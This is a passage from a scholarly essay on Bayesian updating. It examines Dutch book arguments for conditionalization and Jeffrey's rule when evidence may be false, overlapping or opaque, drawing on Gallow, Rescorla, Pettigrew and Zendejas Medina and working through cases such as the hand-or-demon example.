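Gallow sets out Skyrms's two-stage Dutch book argument for this rule. First you have the glimpse, and then someone tells you the object's colour. By Lewis's argument, your credence in "spherical" once you are told "green" must equal your credence in "spherical" given "green" just after the glimpse. But a bookie could also skip the middle stage and bet with you only at the beginning and the end. To be safe from that bookie, your final credence must equal your initial credence in "spherical" given "green". So the glimpse must leave this conditional credence unchanged, and likewise for "blue", which is what Jeffrey's rule requires. Gallow adds that even if the argument works, it needs a further premise to cover someone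 who has the glimpse but never learns the colour.

Gallow's objection has a version for Jeffrey's rule. Suppose you know that you will either glimpse the object, which will raise your credence in "green" to 5/6, or briefly touch it, which will raise your credence in "spherical" to 5/6. If you follow Jeffrey's rule, your credence in "green sphere" will rise to 5/12 either way. The bookie buys a $1 bet on "green sphere" from you for $1/3, sells it back for $5/12, and makes $1/12 for certain.

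Here Gallow thinks the internalist defence isn't available. The internalist would have to hold that you also learn something like "I had such-and-such a glimpse". But if you could become certain of that, you could conditionalize on it and wouldn't need Jeffrey's rule. This is a good reply to someone who wants betting arguments for both rules. It doesn't work against an internalist who agrees with Lewis that evidence always makes you certain of something, because such a person can do without Jeffrey's rule.

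Gallow claims that the Jeffrey version also defeats the argument for ordinary conditionalization, even if evidence that makes you certain of something never overlaps. Gallow's reason is that both rules assume that your prior credences and your evidence settle how you should update. Gallow adapts the case of A, B and Γ to glimpses and touches, and derives a contradiction from this assumption and the ban on Dutch books.

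This claim seems too strong. Conditionalization alone only tells you what to do when you become certain of something. You can accept both it and the ban on Dutch books while holding that the right response to a mere glimpse depends on what else might have happened. An internalist has a reason to treat the cases differently, since evidence that includes the fact that it is your evidence already settles how you came by it.

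The contradiction also depends on a weak step in the argument for Jeffrey's rule. Gallow needs that rule to be the only safe one for the person who will become more confident either of "green" or of "blue". But a bookie who bets with someone only at the beginning and the end can exploit every departure from the rule only if that person's final credence depends on nothing but the colour they are told. Suppose the glimpse will move your credence in "green" to 5/6 or to 1/2, and you plan to keep your credence in "green cube" at 1/3 either way. Your credence in "green sphere" will then be 1/2 or 1/6, whereas Jeffrey's rule requires 5/12 or 1/4. No bookie can exploit you by betting on the object, because you will accept the same bets as someone who thinks the two glimpses equally likely and conditionalizes on which one occurs. To rule out your plan, Skyrms's argument needs the extra assumption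 that the glimpse bears on shape only by way of colour. Without that assumption, Gallow's trio doesn't yield a contradiction, though the Dutch book against the person who follows Jeffrey's rule still works.

### Evidence that may be false

Lewis's theorem assumes that whatever you learn is true. Rescorla (2022) proves a version without this assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*. This version is useful because scientists sometimes update on faulty measurements.

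Staffel and De Bona (2023) explain the change with an example in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*. You have credence 0.8 in e and 0.4 in "p and e". Conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 in p if you learn e, but you plan on 0.4. The bookie sells you a $1 bet on "p and e" for 40 cents and, for 8 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if e is false. If you become certain of e, the bookie buys a $1 bet on p from you for 40 cents. In that case, you lose 8 cents if e is true, but you gain 32 cents if e and p are both false. Rescorla fixes this by making the last bet conditional on e, so that you refund the bookie's 40 cents if e is false. You then lose 8 cents whatever happens.

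The remedy only works if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. With it, the bookie offers you the last bet whatever you learn. If you learn something incompatible with e, you are certain that the bet will be called off, so you have no objection to it. But if the pieces of evidence can overlap, you might object. Suppose someone in the green-or-spherical case plans to have credence 1/3 in "green sphere" on learning "green". Following Rescorla's recipe, the bookie would later try to buy from them, for $1/3, a $1 bet on "green sphere" conditional on "green". If they have learned "spherical", they are certain that the object is a green sphere if it is green, so they won't sell that bet for less than $1.

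Rescorla keeps a similar restriction in a later paper, *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2023), which extends the theorem to evidence that had probability zero beforehand, such as the exact value of a measurement. In the cases this version covers, you become certain, rightly or wrongly, whether each proposition in a fixed family is true, and the bookie has to acquire the same certainties. B becomes certain of "green" while remaining unsure about "spherical", or the other way round, so the theorem doesn't apply to B.

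Allowing false evidence helps the defender with Gallow's memory case. If you can be rationally certain of something false, you can have p as evidence whether or not someone has tampered with your memory. The case then no longer shows that you can be unsure what your evidence is. But this doesn't help with the case of someone who might learn "green" or might learn "spherical".

Pettigrew's (2020) *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* gives a more general argument. He notes that Rescorla assumes the possible pieces of evidence are exclusive and exhaustive, and shows that they needn't be exhaustive. They therefore don't have to form a partition, but they still can't overlap. Pettigrew first proves that you are open to a sure loss exactly when your present credences are not a weighted average of the sets of credences you might have later. To derive conditionalization from this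 result, he needs learning one possible piece of evidence to take your credence in every other to zero, and this fails when the evidence overlaps.

The result about weighted averages doesn't require the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, so it applies to B. If B conditionalizes, B's later credence in "green sphere" will be 1/2 whichever evidence B receives, and no weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 equals B's present credence of 1/3. Pettigrew's theorem therefore implies, as Gallow concludes, that B is open to a sure loss.

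## How to update, and what to give up, if evidence can overlap

If externalists are right that possible pieces of evidence can overlap, we can't keep both conditionalization and the ban on Dutch books. One could revise conditionalization, drop the ban, or look for a better way of arguing from plans to credences. Zendejas Medina discusses a case called "Here's a Hand" that makes these options easy to compare.

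You are about to open your eyes. If you don't have an experience as of a hand, there is no hand. If you do have one, either there is a hand in front of you (the good case) or a demon is deceiving you (the bad case). Suppose your credence is 1/2 that you will have no such experience, 4/10 that you will be in the good case and 1/10 that you will be in the bad case.

Externalists typically say that in the good case you learn that there is a hand, and in the bad case you learn only that you are having the experience. You are having the experience in both cases, so the two pieces of evidence overlap. The evidence in the bad case is also opaque, meaning that you aren't certain in advance that you will learn it exactly when it is true. An internalist would say that in both cases you learn only that you are having the experience, and that you should then have credence 4/5 that there is a hand. The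 externalist has to say what you should believe in the bad case, given that you would have learned more in the good case.

### Changing the rule

If your total evidence is E, auto-epistemic conditionalization tells you to conditionalize on the proposition that your total evidence is E. "My total evidence is that I'm having the experience" is true only in the bad case, so your credence that there is a hand should fall to 0 in that case and rise to 1 in the good case. No bookie can exploit this plan, because the propositions that specify your total evidence always form a partition.

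Hild defended the rule with a Dutch book argument. In 2017, Miriam Schoenfield showed that it also has the highest expected accuracy among plans for responding to your total evidence, where accuracy is how close your credences are to the truth. In *Accurate Updating* (2025), Schultheis calls the rule Metaconditionalization and discusses how it conflicts with ordinary conditionalization if externalism is true.

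The rule has a strange consequence in the bad case. You must become certain that a demon is deceiving you, even though you have learned nothing that distinguishes this case from the good one. The plan scores well for accuracy because, in this example, it makes you certain of the truth whatever happens. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had to exclude a plan like that from their accuracy argument for conditionalization, the "omniscience plan" of believing all and only truths. As Zendejas Medina reports, they excluded it because it requires someone to "respond to information that he does not have". With only three possibilities, each with its own total evidence, auto-epistemic conditionalization is the omniscience plan, so the same reason seems to count against it.

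Gallow objects that the rule is inconsistent with the definition of total evidence as the strongest proposition that your experience has made it rational to be certain of. If it is rational to be certain that you have learned only "I'm having the experience", then your total evidence was all along the stronger proposition that you have learned only this. The rule therefore gives no guidance on how to respond to opaque evidence, because anyone who follows it rationally has no opaque evidence.

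In *Updating for Externalists* (2021), Gallow accommodates Hild's and Schoenfield's views by distinguishing evidence as what experience teaches you from evidence as what you should become certain of. What experience teaches you may overlap with what it might have taught you instead. But if you should always become certain which proposition experience has taught you, then the propositions you might rationally become certain of still form a partition. So Hild and Schoenfield are externalists about what experience teaches you and internalists about rational certainty.

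Gallow's own rule allows for rational uncertainty about your evidence by taking into account that your plans may misfire. As an analogy, suppose you are in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and you try to press the matching button. The button you press changes your credences, which are displayed outside the room, where you can't see them. Your hands shake, so you sometimes press a neighbouring button without noticing. The screen stands for experience and the buttons for your plans.

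If pressing button 2 made you certain that the screen had shown 2, you would sometimes become certain of something false. Suppose the four numbers are equally likely, and you press the matching button 80% of the time and each of its neighbours 10% of the time. After pressing button 2, you should have credence 0.8 that the screen showed 2, and 0.1 each for 1 and 3. You can be certain only that it didn't show 4. Since the other buttons work the same way, the propositions you might become certain of overlap.

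In general, let Te be the proposition that experience has taught you e and nothing stronger, and let Ue be the proposition that you adopt the credences you had planned for e. If experience might teach you any of e₁, …, eₙ, the credence in p that you plan for e should be

C(p | Te₁) × C(Te₁ | Ue) + … + C(p | Teₙ) × C(Teₙ | Ue).

The first factor in each term is your credence in p given a lesson of experience. The second factor is the chance that experience taught you that lesson, given the plan you ended up carrying out. Gallow proves that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, this rule has the highest expected accuracy of the strategies available to someone whose plans can misfire in this way.

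In the hand case, suppose you have a 1 in 10 chance of mixing up the two plans, whichever case you are in. The probability that there is a hand and you adopt the credences planned for the bad case is then 0.04, and the probability that there is no hand and you adopt them is 0.09. Those credences should therefore include a credence of 4/13 that there is a hand, and the ones planned for the good case should include a credence of 36/37 that there is.

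| Rule | Credence in "hand" planned for the bad case | Planned for the good case | Average later credence you expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-epistemic conditionalization | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gallow's rule, with 1 in 10 misfires | 4/13 | 36/37 | 0.4 |
| Conditionalization | 4/5 | 1 | 0.48 |

Gallow's answer depends heavily on how reliable you take yourself to be. If you were as likely to carry out the wrong plan as the right one, both credences would be 4/5. If you were sure to carry out the right plan, the rule would reduce to auto-epistemic conditionalization. Zendejas Medina objects to this last result because it means that ideal reasoners, who know they will follow their plans, can never be unsure of their evidence. An externalist who thinks the bad case leaves you unsure simply because it gives you too little information will not want to attribute that uncertainty to your unreliability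 in carrying out plans.

### Keeping conditionalization and dropping the ban

The other response is to conditionalize in the bad case, which gives you credence 4/5 in a hand, and to deny that being exploitable over time makes you irrational. David Christensen took this view of Dutch books in 1991. Gallow reports that Williamson follows Christensen in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), when considering a betting objection to his own view of inexact perception.

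A married couple illustrates the view. If a husband has credence 0.6 in rain and his wife has credence 0.6 in no rain, a bookie can take 20 cents from the couple whatever the weather, although neither is irrational. If your earlier and later selves are like the husband and wife, a loss that requires bets from both isn't evidence of irrationality either. But I doubt the comparison covers plans for updating, since a husband doesn't choose his wife's credences in advance.

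Dropping the ban also creates a problem that doesn't involve money. In the hand case, a conditionalizer whose credence in "hand" is 0.4 expects it to be 0.48 on average after looking, which violates reflection. Bernhard Salow uses such violations to argue against externalism. In an example that Gallow takes from Salow, you have credence 1/3 that you are popular. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and put it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup, always either cup 1 or cup 3. If all you learn is that this cup is empty, conditionalizing raises your credence that you are popular to 1/2, whichever cup it is. By repeating the procedure, you can become as confident as you like that you are popular. Gallow calls this self-delusion and thinks no sensible theory can allow it.

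A conditionalizer can appeal to Adam Elga's suggestion that you should defer to a rational person only after telling them what their evidence is, since they may not know. This works well in the hand case. If someone told you in the bad case what your total evidence was, your credence in a hand would fall from 4/5 to 0, and the average credence you expect would return to 0.4. Gallow replies that the missing information is irrelevant in the cups case, because whichever cup you see, you can be certain that the rational credence for a conditionalizer is 1/2. That seems right about the cups, but it doesn't apply to the hand case, where you don't know whether the rational credence is 4/5 or 1.

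Nilanjan Das argues in *Externalism and Exploitability* (2022) that externalism casts doubt on using Dutch books to justify updating plans. An earlier abstract of the argument, from the Jowett Society (2018), gives two conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a plan to be safe from diachronic Dutch books. Roughly, the plan must leave you certain what your evidence is, and must not let you conduct an inquiry guaranteed to raise your credence in something. Conditionalization fails the first condition in the bad case and the second in Salow's cups example.

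Das's "evidence externalism" is the thesis that your evidence can include substantial propositions about the external world, a view that Das, in *Externalism and the Value of Information*, attributes to John McDowell, Williamson and Alvin Goldman. It differs from externalism about evidence as defined here, because you could accept it and still think that people always know what their evidence is. For example, someone who is certain to learn whether an object is green or blue will learn something about the external world, but their learning scenario is a partition. Das also claims that evidence externalists have to allow for cases in which conditionalization breaks one of the two conditions.

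Giving up the ban on Dutch books would also mean giving up other arguments that rely on it. Gallow mentions the Dutch book argument for reflection and Christopher Hitchcock's argument about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe about a coin toss that determines how many times she is woken. Other defences of conditionalization would remain, including ones based on symmetry and on consistency in what you suppose.

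Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people should keep beliefs their earlier evidence supported even if their later evidence no longer does, partly because they would otherwise be open to simple Dutch books and could manipulate their evidence to become confident of what they would like to be true. He thinks such considerations bear on epistemic rationality, whereas Christensen and Williamson deny that exploitability over time does.

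### Carrying out only the plans whose conditions you have learned

Zendejas Medina also reaches 4/5 in the bad case, but thinks that rational people must stick to their plans. He argues that a plan binds you only once you have learned that its condition is true. Suppose you are playing poker and rightly conclude that the best plan is to raise if you have the best hand at the table. The next card gives you the best hand, but you can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that you are losing. You aren't required to raise, even though the condition of your plan is true.

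In the bad case too, auto-epistemic conditionalization follows the best plan for the condition "my total evidence is that I'm having the experience". That condition is true, but you have learned only that you are having the experience, so you should carry out the best plan for having the experience.

Zendejas Medina derives this requirement from two principles:

- Irrelevance: if what you learn rules out no possibility in which p is true, your preferences among plans for p should stay the same.
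- Implementation: if your evidence entails p, and you prefer one plan for p to every other plan for p that you could carry out, you carry it out.

Suppose you planned to wear a raincoat rather than take an umbrella if it rained. If all you have learned is that it is raining, you have no reason to reconsider, but you would have one if you had learned more. For example, someone who planned to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100 may keep it if they learn both that they have been offered $100 and that the ticket has won. Likewise, someone in the good case isn't bound by their plan for learning "I'm having the experience", because they have also learned that there is a hand.

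His practical argument for conditionalization then needs only a single bet. Suppose that on learning "I'm having the experience" you would have some credence q in a hand, with q below 4/5. Someone offers you, for $q, a bet that pays $1 if there is a hand. The bet is fair by your new credence, so buying it is optional. But before opening your eyes, you preferred the plan of buying the bet if you had the experience, because its expected profit given the experience was 4/5 − q. You have now learned exactly that condition, so you must buy. Buying can't be both required and optional, so q can't be below 4/5. A similar argument shows that it can't be above 4/5. The follower of auto-epistemic conditionalization does particularly badly here, because in the bad case they don't care whether they get a free bet on a hand, although they had planned to take it if they had the experience and had valued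 it at 80 cents on that condition.

In this argument, you evaluate a plan for "I'm having the experience" by completing it with some plan for not having the experience and comparing the results. This requires only that those two conditions form a partition, even if the things you might learn don't, so the argument also applies to opaque evidence.

This is more a replacement for the Dutch book argument than a defense of it. Zendejas Medina keeps Lewis's idea that inconsistent valuations are a fault, but his argument has no series of bets and no guaranteed loss. He also has to give up the premise that rational people are never open to Dutch books, at least if the bookie is allowed to react to their total evidence.

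The argument depends heavily on Irrelevance, which excludes the contrastive view of evidence. Under Irrelevance, learning "green" rules out no possibility in which the object is green, whatever you might have learned instead. So the argument shows how a noncontrastivist can defend conditionalization, but it won't persuade a contrastivist. Zendejas Medina offers some independent support for the noncontrastive view. Whether rain supports a hypothesis seems to depend on how rain is related to that hypothesis, not on how your having evidence of rain is related to it.

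Gallow also considers the worry that conditionalization is no longer a matter of coherence, since in the bad case you don't know which proposition you ought to conditionalize on. He answers that what is best from your perspective can differ from what you can know to be best from your perspective, because your evidence is part of your perspective and you can be unsure what your evidence is. An externalist can consistently say this, but it weakens the charge of incoherence. Lewis's original subject could work out that their prices clashed, whereas someone who fails to conditionalize in the bad case may be unable to tell that they have gone wrong.

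Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, defends conditionalization differently. She argues that conditionalizing is a bad plan, given how we naturally assess plans, but a good disposition to have. This supports keeping the rule while giving up plan-based arguments for it. But it doesn't remove the Dutch book, because Gallow's bookie exploits people through their dispositions, whether or not they planned anything.

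### Which bookies count

How bad it is to conditionalize in the hand case depends on what the bookie can do. Before you open your eyes, you sell a bookie, for $0.80, a $1 bet that there is a hand, conditional on your having the experience. You will then be willing to buy the bet back for $1 in the good case and $0.80 in the bad case. If the bookie charges those prices, you lose $0.20 in the good case and break even otherwise.

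To exploit you, the bookie has to react to your total evidence. A bookie who must make the same offers in both cases can't do it. Suppose a bet offered after you have the experience would gain you x in the good case and y in the bad case, where either number may be negative. You accept it in the good case only if x is at least 0, and in the bad case only if 4/5 × x + 1/5 × y is at least 0.

| When you accept | Expected value by your prior credences | Why it isn't negative |
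|---|---|---|
| In both cases | 4/10 × x + 1/10 × y | It is half of 4/5 × x + 1/5 × y |
| Only in the good case | 4/10 × x | x is at least 0 |
| Only in the bad case | 1/10 × y | x is negative, so y must be positive |

If you don't have the experience, you accept only bets that won't lose you money in that case. The bets you accepted beforehand also had a non-negative expected value. So the whole series has a non-negative expected value, and if it can lose you money, it can also win you some. For example, if the bookie charges $1 to return the conditional bet in both cases, you lose $1/5 in the good case. But in the bad case you refuse to buy it back, and you keep the $4/5 you were paid.

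A bookie who can react to your evidence doesn't need the first bet to exploit you. In the bad case only, the bookie could sell you a bet that pays $1 if there is a hand, for 80 cents. You would think the price fair but be certain to lose, since there is no hand in the bad case. By Gallow's definition, this single offer makes you exploitable. Gallow would say that the bookie knows no more than you do and is only disposed to react to your evidence, as you are. But a bookie who sells bets on hands only to people who are being deceived looks a lot like an insider trader, and it is hard to see why losing to one should count against your credences.

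Rescorla makes a similar criticism of van Fraassen's Dutch book argument for reflection. On one form of reflection, your present credence in something should be r on the supposition that your later credence in it will be r. Van Fraassen's bookie exploits violations by making a final offer exactly when your new credence is r. Rescorla points out that a bookie could be mistaken about your credence, and you might then win. In the hand case, a bookie who mistakes the good case for the bad one will sell you a winning bet for 4/5, and you will gain 1/5. You can't justify the bookie's access by saying that you know your own credences, because introspection is fallible. Someone in the bad case who is sure they have conditionalized, but unsure what their evidence is, must also be unsure of their credences.

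Rescorla directs this criticism only at the argument for reflection, and leaves open whether the one for conditionalization succeeds. Extending the criticism to overlapping evidence makes the hand case fairly harmless, but doesn't help someone who will learn either "green" or "spherical", because a bookie can take 1/6 from them by making the same offers every time. Zendejas Medina's principles don't prevent this loss. They count a plan to buy a bet on "green sphere" for 1/2 as fair for "green" and also for "spherical", but both calculations include the green sphere, the only object on which the bet wins, even though the person will buy the bet only once.

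The two cases involve different kinds of externalism. In the hand case, one possible piece of evidence entails the other, so you can keep the positive access principle from the argument about the unmarked clock. If you might learn only "green" or only "spherical", positive access fails. An externalist who accepts that principle can conditionalize in the hand case without fearing a bookie who makes the same offers in both cases, and can deny that the green-or-spherical case is possible. An externalist who rejects it, as Williamson does, has to change the rule or accept that a rational person can foresee that updating a certain way will lose her 1/6 and still update that way.
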